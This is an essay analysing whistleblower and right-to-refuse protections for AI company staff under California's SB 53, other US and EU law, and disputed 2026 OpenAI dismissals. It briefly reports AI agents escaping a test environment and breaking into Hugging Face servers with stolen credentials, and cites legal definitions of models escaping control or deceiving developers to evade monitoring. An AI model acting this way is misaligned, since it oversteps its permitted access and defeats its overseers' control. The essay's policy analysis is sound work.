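An employer can't withdraw a legal right as easily as it can end a voluntary practice, such as counting how often its staff override a system. But most of the relevant laws protect people who report a danger, and few protect people who refuse to contribute to it.

Even if the law bars a company from punishing an engineer for telling the state's attorney general that a model is dangerous, the company may be free to fire her for refusing to prepare that model for release.

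### Refusing to break the law

Section 1102.5(c) of California's Labor Code prohibits employers from retaliating against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a statute or regulation. It applies in every industry.

Someone who refuses has to be surer of the law than someone who reports. The neighboring clause on reporting protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer broke the law, even if they are wrong. The clause on refusing doesn't mention belief, and in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court held that the refused activity must be one that would actually break the law. An engineer who misreads a complicated AI statute could therefore be protected for reporting a release but not for refusing to work on it.

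SB 53, California's 2025 AI law, has probably made the right to refuse more useful. It requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that breaks its own framework now breaks state law. In the earlier example, a manager wants an engineer to let a model pass without one of its usual safety tests. She can probably refuse if the framework promises that test, but probably not if the test is only a custom. The company could also rewrite the framework before skipping the test, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

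Employees in California can also sue if their dismissal violated a fundamental public policy. In the leading case, *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), a man said his employer had dismissed him for refusing to help fix gasoline prices. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, thinks this rule gives AI employees significant rights without the burdens of SB 53. But the employee must tie the policy to an existing law, which is difficult when the danger is new. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether such protection will apply.

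### Refusing dangerous work

In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks before. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld the federal regulation that protected them.

That regulation applies only when a worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative, and has too little time to call in an inspector. Where possible, the worker must first ask the employer to fix the problem.

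It also concerns dangers that workers face on the job. An engineer who prepares a dangerous model for release is physically safe at work. If she thinks the model might one day kill everyone, the danger she fears is no greater for her than for anyone else, and it isn't imminent.

### Refusing together

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that a company could not fire seven workers for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

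Engineers who object to a release would have more trouble. The law protects employees' interests as employees, such as their pay, safety and freedom from retaliation. A walkout solely over danger to the public might not be protected. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked its programs but did not mention their dispute over working conditions.

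The law also generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work and refuse only the tasks they dislike. To be protected, they would have to stop work altogether and lose their pay, and the company could hire permanent replacements.

Supervisors have no protection under this law. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to exercise certain other powers. If a senior colleague directs a junior team's work and joins its protest, the company might be free to dismiss her for it, even though it could not punish the team.

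### Refusing lawful work

None of these rules clearly protects a California engineer who refuses lawful work because she thinks it could cause a catastrophe. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law comes much closer. It protects workers who refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. Staff in the New York offices of AI companies may therefore have a right their colleagues in San Francisco lack. The danger would still have to be specific, so a general fear of superintelligence would probably not be enough.

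Another precedent, from British law, could matter to Google DeepMind's staff in London. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef walked out rather than cook chicken that he believed was unfit to eat. British law protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves or "other persons" from serious and imminent danger, and an appeal tribunal held that these persons could include the public. An engineer who fears what a model might do next year would find it harder than the chef to show that the danger is imminent.

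### What SB 53 lets employees report

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, extended the right to report, further for some employees than for others. It did not create a general right to refuse.

Any employee can use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53, such as a company failing to follow its framework or making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only a "covered employee" has SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, or deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

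LawAI thinks the definition could cover much of a company's staff or only part of its safety team. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can be a critical safety incident, so anyone who works on information security might count. A court may eventually decide, but an engineer has to judge whether she is covered before she reports anything. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments, which also excluded contractors.

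A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

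- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a model would help people carry out 40 separate bombings that killed ten people each. The risk does not qualify despite the 400 deaths, because no single incident kills more than 50 people and ordinary explosives are not on the list. The list also does not include cyberattacks that a person directs, however large.

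The definition is also hard to apply to small chances of great harm. If an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that a release will lead to 1,000 deaths, she can't tell from the law whether that risk is "material". LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting, and notes that New York's law covers serious harm to even one person.

SB 53 also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. If the Pentagon used a model lawfully but dangerously, this part of the law would not protect an engineer who warned about it. Luskin objects that lawful government activity can be deadly, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

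Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The law doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

Even a protected report may achieve little because, according to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual report on what covered employees have reported, which should give the first public evidence of whether anyone uses this right.

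### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It places additional duties on those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies above the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as above the revenue threshold too.

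That list is almost certainly too short now. Anthropic, Google and Meta all passed the revenue threshold before 2026, so the only question is whether they have used enough computing. Companies seldom publish how much they use, but they have trained much more capable models since January, and the law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Anthropic had already published a framework for complying with the law in December 2025. xAI has since joined SpaceX, whose revenue now counts toward xAI's total. All the leading American developers are therefore probably covered, and probably as large developers. But the law doesn't require the state to publish a list, so employees at a smaller company may have to guess whether it is covered.

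### Contracts and penalties

SB 53 prohibits a developer from making or enforcing any contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop such an employee from warning the attorney general. But this provision would not invalidate an agreement that only stops her from criticizing the company in public. It also doesn't mention former employees, so it is unclear how much it would help someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position, who has resigned and then has to decide whether to sign such an agreement.

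The official penalty for retaliation is small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for misleading the public about a catastrophic risk, but at most $10,000 for punishing the employee who reported it.

A lawsuit is a more serious threat. SB 53 lets a court award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, and LawAI thinks she could also recover damages. Luskin is less sure, because SB 53 doesn't explicitly provide for back pay or compensation. Luskin also notes that the law permits agreements that send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case. Other employees may then never learn what happened.

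The law's best remedy may be a quick temporary order. A judge can issue one if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees. Appealing does not suspend the order. For an engineer with 60 days to find a new visa sponsor, getting the job back within weeks would help far more than winning damages years later.

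### The federal proposals

No federal law protects AI employees in general. Some may have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities fraud at a listed company, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. That protection could soon matter more because OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public. An engineer might then qualify if she revealed that her company had misled investors about a model's safety, but not if the company had described the danger honestly, because she would have no fraud to report.

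In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which is broader than SB 53.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks above the threshold | Failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security |
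| Who may report them | Covered employees | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Forced arbitration | Permitted | Prohibited |
| Remedies | Court orders and attorney's fees; damages uncertain | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation and attorney's fees |

The bill would make retaliation much more expensive. In the earlier invented example, replacing the engineer cost her employer $200,000. If it dismissed her for reporting a danger, California's penalty would raise that to $210,000. Suppose she would have earned $250,000 a year and is out of work for 18 months. Double back pay would be $750,000. If the employer thinks she has a 50% chance of winning, its expected cost of dismissing her rises to $575,000, before legal fees. But the bill protects people for providing information, so she would have no claim if she only refused to do the work.

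Another weakness in the bill is its standard of danger, which requires an employee to reasonably believe both that a danger exists and that the company has failed to respond to it appropriately. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), recommends removing the second requirement because the bill doesn't define it. If an engineer discovered a danger on Monday and told a regulator on Tuesday, before her managers had time to act, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond.

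The bill extends protection to contractors but, AIWI observes, no further. It also defines an employer as someone who pays the person for their work. To stay independent, METR takes no payment for its assessments, so its staff might have no protection against a company that cut off their access.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The original bill already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on it by adding them. The two also have much the same standard of danger, ban on forced arbitration and remedies. The amendment's advantage is political, because Congress nearly always passes a defense bill.

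The Great American AI Act, a much larger proposal, also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues credit it "to an extent" with protecting reasonable beliefs and barring forced arbitration, but consider Grassley's bill the strongest. They don't establish whether the proposal covers contractors, what remedies it offers, or whether it protects reports of dangers that break no law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the proposal would override state AI laws for three years. If those laws include SB 53, California employees could lose their state protections and be left with weaker federal ones.

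None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

- **Grassley's bill** was still in committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.
- **The defense bill** had stalled in the Senate. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, as Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported, but Senate Democrats had just blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's text, so the whistleblower amendment had probably not had a vote.
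- **The Great American AI Act** began as a 269-page draft for public comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). In July, House members introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described. By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

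This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it has not passed a bill by then, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### What European law adds

Since August 2, 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders, and the staff of subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation at work over the report. LawAI thinks California's lack of this protection could deter reporting in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

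Under the directive, people can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. They can go to the press if they have reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. They can also go to the press immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. Employers cannot use a contract, including an arbitration agreement, to take these rights away.

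But the directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law. A breach can include an act that defeats a rule's purpose without violating its wording, and the person reporting it needs only a reasonable suspicion. Someone who reports a danger that no EU rule addresses is not protected unless their own country's law goes further.

For the most powerful general-purpose models, the gap is smaller than it seems. The AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include help with weapons and loss of control. An engineer who thinks a release is dangerous can often argue that the company has broken the law by not reducing the risk enough. The gap is wider for high-risk systems, because most of the postponed duties do not yet apply. Until they do, staff might have to rely on another EU law, such as the one on data protection.

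### One engineer under each law

Suppose an engineer helps train models at a large developer. She reasonably believes that a planned release could help someone build a chemical weapon and kill hundreds of people in one attack. The company has followed its framework, described the risk honestly and broken no law. She refuses to finish her part of the work and reports the danger to the government.

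| Law | Can she refuse? | Can she report? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | No | No |
| SB 53 | No | Yes, if she is a covered employee |
| National Labor Relations Act | Probably not, if she acts alone | Probably not, if she acts alone |
| New York's law, if she works there | Probably | Probably, but she normally has to try to tell her employer first |
| Grassley's bill or the defense amendment | No | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company has not responded appropriately |
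| EU Whistleblower Directive, if she works in the EU | No | Not if the release is consistent with EU rules and their purpose |

Small changes in the facts would change these answers. If she tested models for dangerous capabilities instead of training them, SB 53 would almost certainly cover her report. If the company had announced that its model could not help with chemical weapons, any employee with good reason to think this was false could report the misleading statement. Her protection may therefore depend more on what the company has said publicly than on how dangerous the model is.

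She also has a problem if her report contains technical secrets. Since 2016, federal law has allowed people to disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She suspects no violation, so even if SB 53 protects her from dismissal, she may not be protected from a lawsuit over the secrets.

### The case for narrower laws

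LawAI generally favors stronger protection but explains why a law can be too broad. If employees could disclose anything about an advanced model, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Public disclosures could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability.

These are good reasons to limit who receives a report, but weaker reasons to limit which dangers people may report. A law could protect a confidential warning about a risk to 20 people without protecting someone who publishes the model's weights. Grassley's bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people in the company with authority to act, but not to the press. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. A government office could still leak secrets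 or lose them to hackers, so LawAI recommends sending reports to an agency with experience handling sensitive information.

Security is also a reason for broader protection. LawAI notes that Grassley's bill covers reports of weaknesses that could let foreign countries or others steal a company's models. If employees cannot safely report such a weakness, it may go unfixed.

Employees outside safety teams also see dangers. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, and under a narrow reading of SB 53 he would not have been a covered employee. A better justification for limiting protection to safety staff is that their reports are likely to be well informed, but a reasonable-belief standard already excludes people who have no good basis for their concerns, whatever their job.

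Employers may also fear that an underperforming employee will report a minor risk to make himself harder to dismiss. Both SB 53 and Grassley's bill let a company defend a dismissal by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That protects honest employers, although proving it costs money. Illinois accepts this cost for all employers, not only AI companies, by protecting employees who report what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

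The strongest argument for a narrow law may be that it can pass. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Anthropic supported SB 53, but two industry groups opposed it and three more, including TechNet, wanted changes. Luskin thinks the resulting law is almost unusable for whistleblowers. I think that is too harsh, because SB 53 turned many of the companies' safety promises into legal duties, and any employee can now report a breach.

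A broad right to refuse is harder to justify than a broad right to report, because a refusal can stop the work, while a report leaves the decision to someone else. But a right to refuse need not let one person stop the work. US law already prohibits many hospitals from punishing staff who refuse, for reasons of conscience, to assist in an abortion, and the hospital can ask someone else. An AI law could similarly let an engineer decline work that she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. The company could reassign the task and move her to other work at the same pay, but it could not dismiss her.

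## Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI and the problem of proof

Whistleblower laws don't stop a company from dismissing a critic for an unrelated reason, so a case often depends on whether anyone can prove the real reason. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a product and three safety researchers who had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. Both times, the company said their views were not the reason.

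### The three researchers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then gave two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, six days to examine what had happened. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI for that work, and Mikita Balesni was also involved in the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's program of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

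The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three posted about AI risk in September. Balesni put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Three weeks later he lost his job. On October 1, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It said the violations included work involving an outside evaluator. The researchers replied a week later with a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and separate posts about what the company had told each of them.

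- **Korbak** wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody put it in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies sharing any. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
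- **Wang** wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it never did. Koch and his co-writers add that, by her account, she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

The three also denied being the source of an article in The Information about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They said they had acted within "the working norms of the time" and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

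OpenAI disputes this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the three broke its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company has not published what it thinks they shared.

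Later that month, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on October 29 what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by November 13.

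No lawsuit, settlement or finding by OpenAI's board appears to be public as of early December 2026. The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR has not come true. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR.

### The executive who opposed a product

Ryan Beiermeister led the OpenAI team that wrote the usage rules for its products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed her in early January, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She reportedly doubted that the company could keep that content away from teenagers or reliably block material that sexualized children.

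OpenAI said it dismissed Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

An employer has to take a discrimination complaint seriously whoever it concerns, and it would be unfair to the colleague who complained if the manager's opposition to a product protected her from the consequences. But a company that wanted to get rid of the manager could also have used a weak complaint as a pretext. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after the manager objected to the product, who investigated, and how OpenAI treated other managers in similar cases.

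Her case should be easier to resolve than the researchers' because an investigator could examine how she treated a colleague separately from what she thought of adult mode. With Korbak and Balesni, the conversations alleged to be misconduct may also have been their safety work.

### How California decides

Lawyers distinguish between two kinds of unlawful dismissal that people often confuse. In a *pretext* case, the employer gives one reason to hide the real one. In a *mixed-motive* case, the stated reason is genuine, but the employer also wanted to punish the employee for speaking up.

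California's general whistleblower law covers both. A case has two steps.

1. The employee must show that it is more likely than not that something the law protects, such as reporting a crime to a manager, was a contributing factor in the dismissal. It need not be the main one.
2. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If it can, it wins, even if retaliation also played a part.

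SB 53 sets the same test for the safety staff it covers.

The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that an employee does not have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman, said his supervisor had told him to ruin slow-selling paint by tinting it the wrong color, so the company would not have to buy it back from a store. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline and later lost his job, which the company blamed on his poor sales. A federal court ruled against Lawson because he could not show that this explanation was false, but the California court held that the federal court had used the wrong test.

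The second step is hard for the company to meet because "clear and convincing" means highly probable. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee wins, because 60% meets her standard of "more likely than not" but falls short of the company's higher standard.

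OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, shows what evidence on the second step might look like. According to *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, the official reason was mainly that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers six months earlier. But Aschenbrenner said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not also written a memo about its security. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. If his account is right and the law protected the memo, OpenAI could hardly have argued that it would have dismissed him for the leak alone.

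### Applying the test to the researchers

The researchers might fail at the first step, before anyone asked about OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organizations and thought the law probably shouldn't protect them. He reserved judgment on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

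So even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for talking to METR, and talking to METR was his job, he would need another basis for a whistleblower claim. All three worked on safety, so they may well have told managers about problems, and California law protects employees who report lawbreaking even when reporting is part of their job. It also protects employees whose employer believes they may talk to the authorities. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and AI risks. The three would have a much stronger case if OpenAI had dismissed them because it feared they would help investigators, but there is no public sign of that.

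| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did they do something the law protects? | Contact with METR and posts on social media, which the whistleblower law does not cover | Any report to a manager or an agency of a breach of the law, or of a catastrophic risk |
| Did it contribute to the dismissal? | The timing, and what the three say OpenAI told them | Who made the decision, what they knew, and what started the investigation |
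| Would OpenAI have dismissed them anyway? | Its statement that they broke policies more than once | The messages, the rules in force, and how OpenAI treated others who did the same |

The timing of the dismissals favors neither side. They came within weeks of the researchers' posts, which looks suspicious, but also a month after The Information's article about Astra, when any company would have been looking for a leak. A leak investigation usually starts with the people who worked on the subject, and they are often the ones who raised concerns about it.

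The reason a company began an investigation matters. It might search an employee's messages solely because she made a protected report, and then find a real breach. The breach would be a legitimate reason to dismiss her, but she could argue that it was not independent of her report, because the company would never have searched without it.

Wang's case may be the easiest of the three to settle. OpenAI should have records of her request to the IT department, when she opened the inbox, and her report. If these confirm her account, dismissal was a very harsh punishment for one accidental click, and it would be reasonable to suspect another motive. If they show that she read the executive's email repeatedly, most employers would have dismissed her too.

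### Why a breach and a pretext can look alike

OpenAI has good reason to control what its staff tell outsiders. At least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites. Sharing such details, even with good intentions, could help a hacker or a foreign government steal a model's weights, and an outside researcher's laptop may be much less secure than OpenAI's own systems. The company also cannot take information back once it is out, so it has reason to act before any harm is visible.

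But outside evaluators are useful only if they learn things the public doesn't know. A researcher who explains to METR why OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop a group of agents has to describe the monitoring. Whether this is a breach depends on details such as what METR could already see and whether a manager had approved the conversation.

The people who know those details also have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI might have to reveal the sensitive information to prove that someone mishandled it, and its lawyers may advise it to say nothing about former employees. The researchers could commit a breach by publishing the messages to clear their names. METR, which still needs OpenAI's cooperation, declined to comment to NPR. OpenAI's silence and the researchers' failure to publish the messages are therefore poor evidence against either side.

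Disappearing messages make a leak harder to prove or disprove, because once they are gone, neither the company nor the researcher can show what was in them. Someone leaking secrets would want such messages, but so would a careful researcher who worries about losing a phone.

If a rule is vague, even a proven breach may be weak evidence of why a company dismissed someone. Suppose a company forbids staff to share "sensitive information" without defining it, and 80 of its 100 safety researchers have told an outsider something that would count. If the company wants to get rid of a critic and searches her messages, it has a four in five chance of finding a real violation. Under a precise rule that only five of the 100 had broken, the chance would be one in 20. It therefore matters how OpenAI treated other people who talked to METR and Redwood Research. If it overlooked the same conduct in colleagues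 who had not criticized it, a real breach would not explain why these three lost their jobs.

Someone both sides trusted, such as a retired judge, could resolve much of this without publishing secrets. OpenAI could give the judge the messages, policies and investigators' notes, and the judge could announce only whether each person broke a rule and whether others had kept their jobs after doing the same. A court can also examine confidential evidence in private, but only if somebody sues, and an arbitration clause could keep even the result from the public.

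### What colleagues can reasonably infer

Koch and his co-writers, who support AI whistleblowers, argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly sharing it. The sequence is awkward but not necessarily contradictory, because a company can open one channel to evaluators and still punish staff who use another.

Colleagues could also check whether other people who openly criticized OpenAI still work there. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't count as criticism, because OpenAI endorsed it. Even if most critics have kept their jobs, that would not settle the matter, because a company that wanted to frighten its staff would need to dismiss only a few.

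The dismissals can make an engineer more cautious even if she finds OpenAI's account more likely than the researchers'. Suppose she used to think that speaking frankly with an evaluator carried a 2% chance of losing her job. She now sees a 25% chance that OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext, and in that case she puts her own risk at 20%. Otherwise she puts it at 4%, still higher than before, because she no longer knows what she is allowed to say. Her overall estimate is (0.25 × 20%) + (0.75 × 4%) = 8%, four times what it was. In Granovetter's threshold model, a few people becoming more cautious in this way could lead many more to stay silent.

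If OpenAI dismissed the three for mishandling information, an engineer who keeps her criticism inside the company has nothing new to fear. She has reason to be more careful in meetings only if that explanation was a pretext. OpenAI could therefore reassure many of its staff by showing that the breach was real, or by letting someone independent confirm it. Its repeated statements that it does not punish people for raising concerns add little, because it would make them even if they were false.

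### Whether clear rules would help

The researchers and OpenAI seem to agree on part of the remedy. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues call well-defined procedures for working with outsiders an essential safety mechanism, and OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

A useful policy would list what staff may never share, such as weights, passwords and plans of the company's infrastructure, and what they may tell a named evaluator without asking. For everything in between, an employee could ask a designated person in writing, who would have to answer within, say, two working days. Everyone would use a channel that keeps messages, so a later dispute would not depend on memory. An employee who promptly reported an accidental breach would normally get a warning.

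These rules would also protect OpenAI. An employee who ignored a specific written refusal would have little defense, and the company could much more easily prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. OpenAI should also give written reasons when it dismisses someone. Korbak says he received none, which makes it hard for him to answer the charge and leaves OpenAI open to the suspicion that it chose its reasons afterwards.

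Clear rules can still be bad. A company could define sensitive information so broadly that staff could tell an evaluator almost nothing, or take so long to answer questions that the evaluator's visit ended first. A list also can't anticipate everything an engineer might learn during an incident like the one at Hugging Face, when delay could be dangerous. And managers could still use a precise rule as a pretext by enforcing it only against people they already wanted to dismiss. To check for that, OpenAI's board could review each year who had broken the rules, what punishment they received, and whether they had recently raised a concern.

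## Whether anonymous reporting and escalation work

An engineer who fears that her employer would find a pretext to dismiss her can try to report anonymously. If the company doesn't know who complained, it can't single her out, and there is no later dispute about its motives. But anonymity also weakens her legal protection somewhat. If her managers correctly guess that she made the report and dismiss her, she has to show that it contributed to their decision, and they can say they never knew she had made it.

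### How an anonymous channel works

A report to a well-designed channel goes through five steps.

1. The engineer fills in a web form or calls a phone line. She leaves no name and receives a case number and a password.
2. She uses these to log in again and answer questions. Without this two-way contact, an investigator who lacked one detail might have to close the case.
3. Someone who had no part in the disputed decision collects documents and interviews people.
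4. If the first recipient cannot resolve the problem, or helped to cause it, the report goes past the manager to a senior executive or the board.
5. The company tells her what it found and what it will do, so she can decide whether to go to a regulator.

The fourth step matters most when the complaint is about a release, because the engineer's manager probably didn't make that decision and can't reverse it.

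### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large AI developers in California to provide anonymous reporting channels. A covered employee must be able to use the channel if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must also give its officers and directors, except any whom a report implicates, a summary of reports and responses (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025).

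The quarterly summary informs directors of complaints that managers might prefer to suppress, and a director who has read a warning cannot later claim ignorance. But if an engineer reports a problem just after one summary, the company could release the model before the next one, almost three months later.

LawAI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. Suppose a safety engineer hears from a colleague that a model gave a tester useful advice on making a nerve agent. She believes him and reports it without seeing the results. A court might find one colleague's remark too little to give her reasonable cause, so if the company works out who she is and dismisses her, she may have no claim. This gap exposes engineers who have only part of the evidence, and they have the most reason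 to ask for an investigation.

The law also doesn't define a "reasonable" channel. A company could let its own lawyers run the channel, although their duty is to the company. The law doesn't explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify the person who reported, either.

### What the companies have published

In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy on raising concerns with a 13-page one. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. Staff and contractors can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line", which the company's Compliance team manages. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. After some investigations, including those into retaliation, it may check on the person who made the report 30 to 45 days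 later.

The policy also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, including intentional breaches of OpenAI's own AI safety policies. An engineer who refuses to skip a test those policies require therefore has OpenAI's written promise not to punish her, though AIWI found it unclear whether she could enforce it. If skipping the test breaks no rule, the policy protects her for raising the concern but not for refusing to skip it.

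OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct. According to its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the review is meant to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. Compliance may send the concern to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people have already considered it. This works well if an executive has not heard about a failed test, but badly if the executive knows about the test and has accepted the risk, because Compliance then decides whether the board hears of it. AIWI found no way to appeal that decision.

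AIWI also noted that the policy does not mention SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly summaries. OpenAI may provide both anyway, but an employee cannot tell from the policy whether it does.

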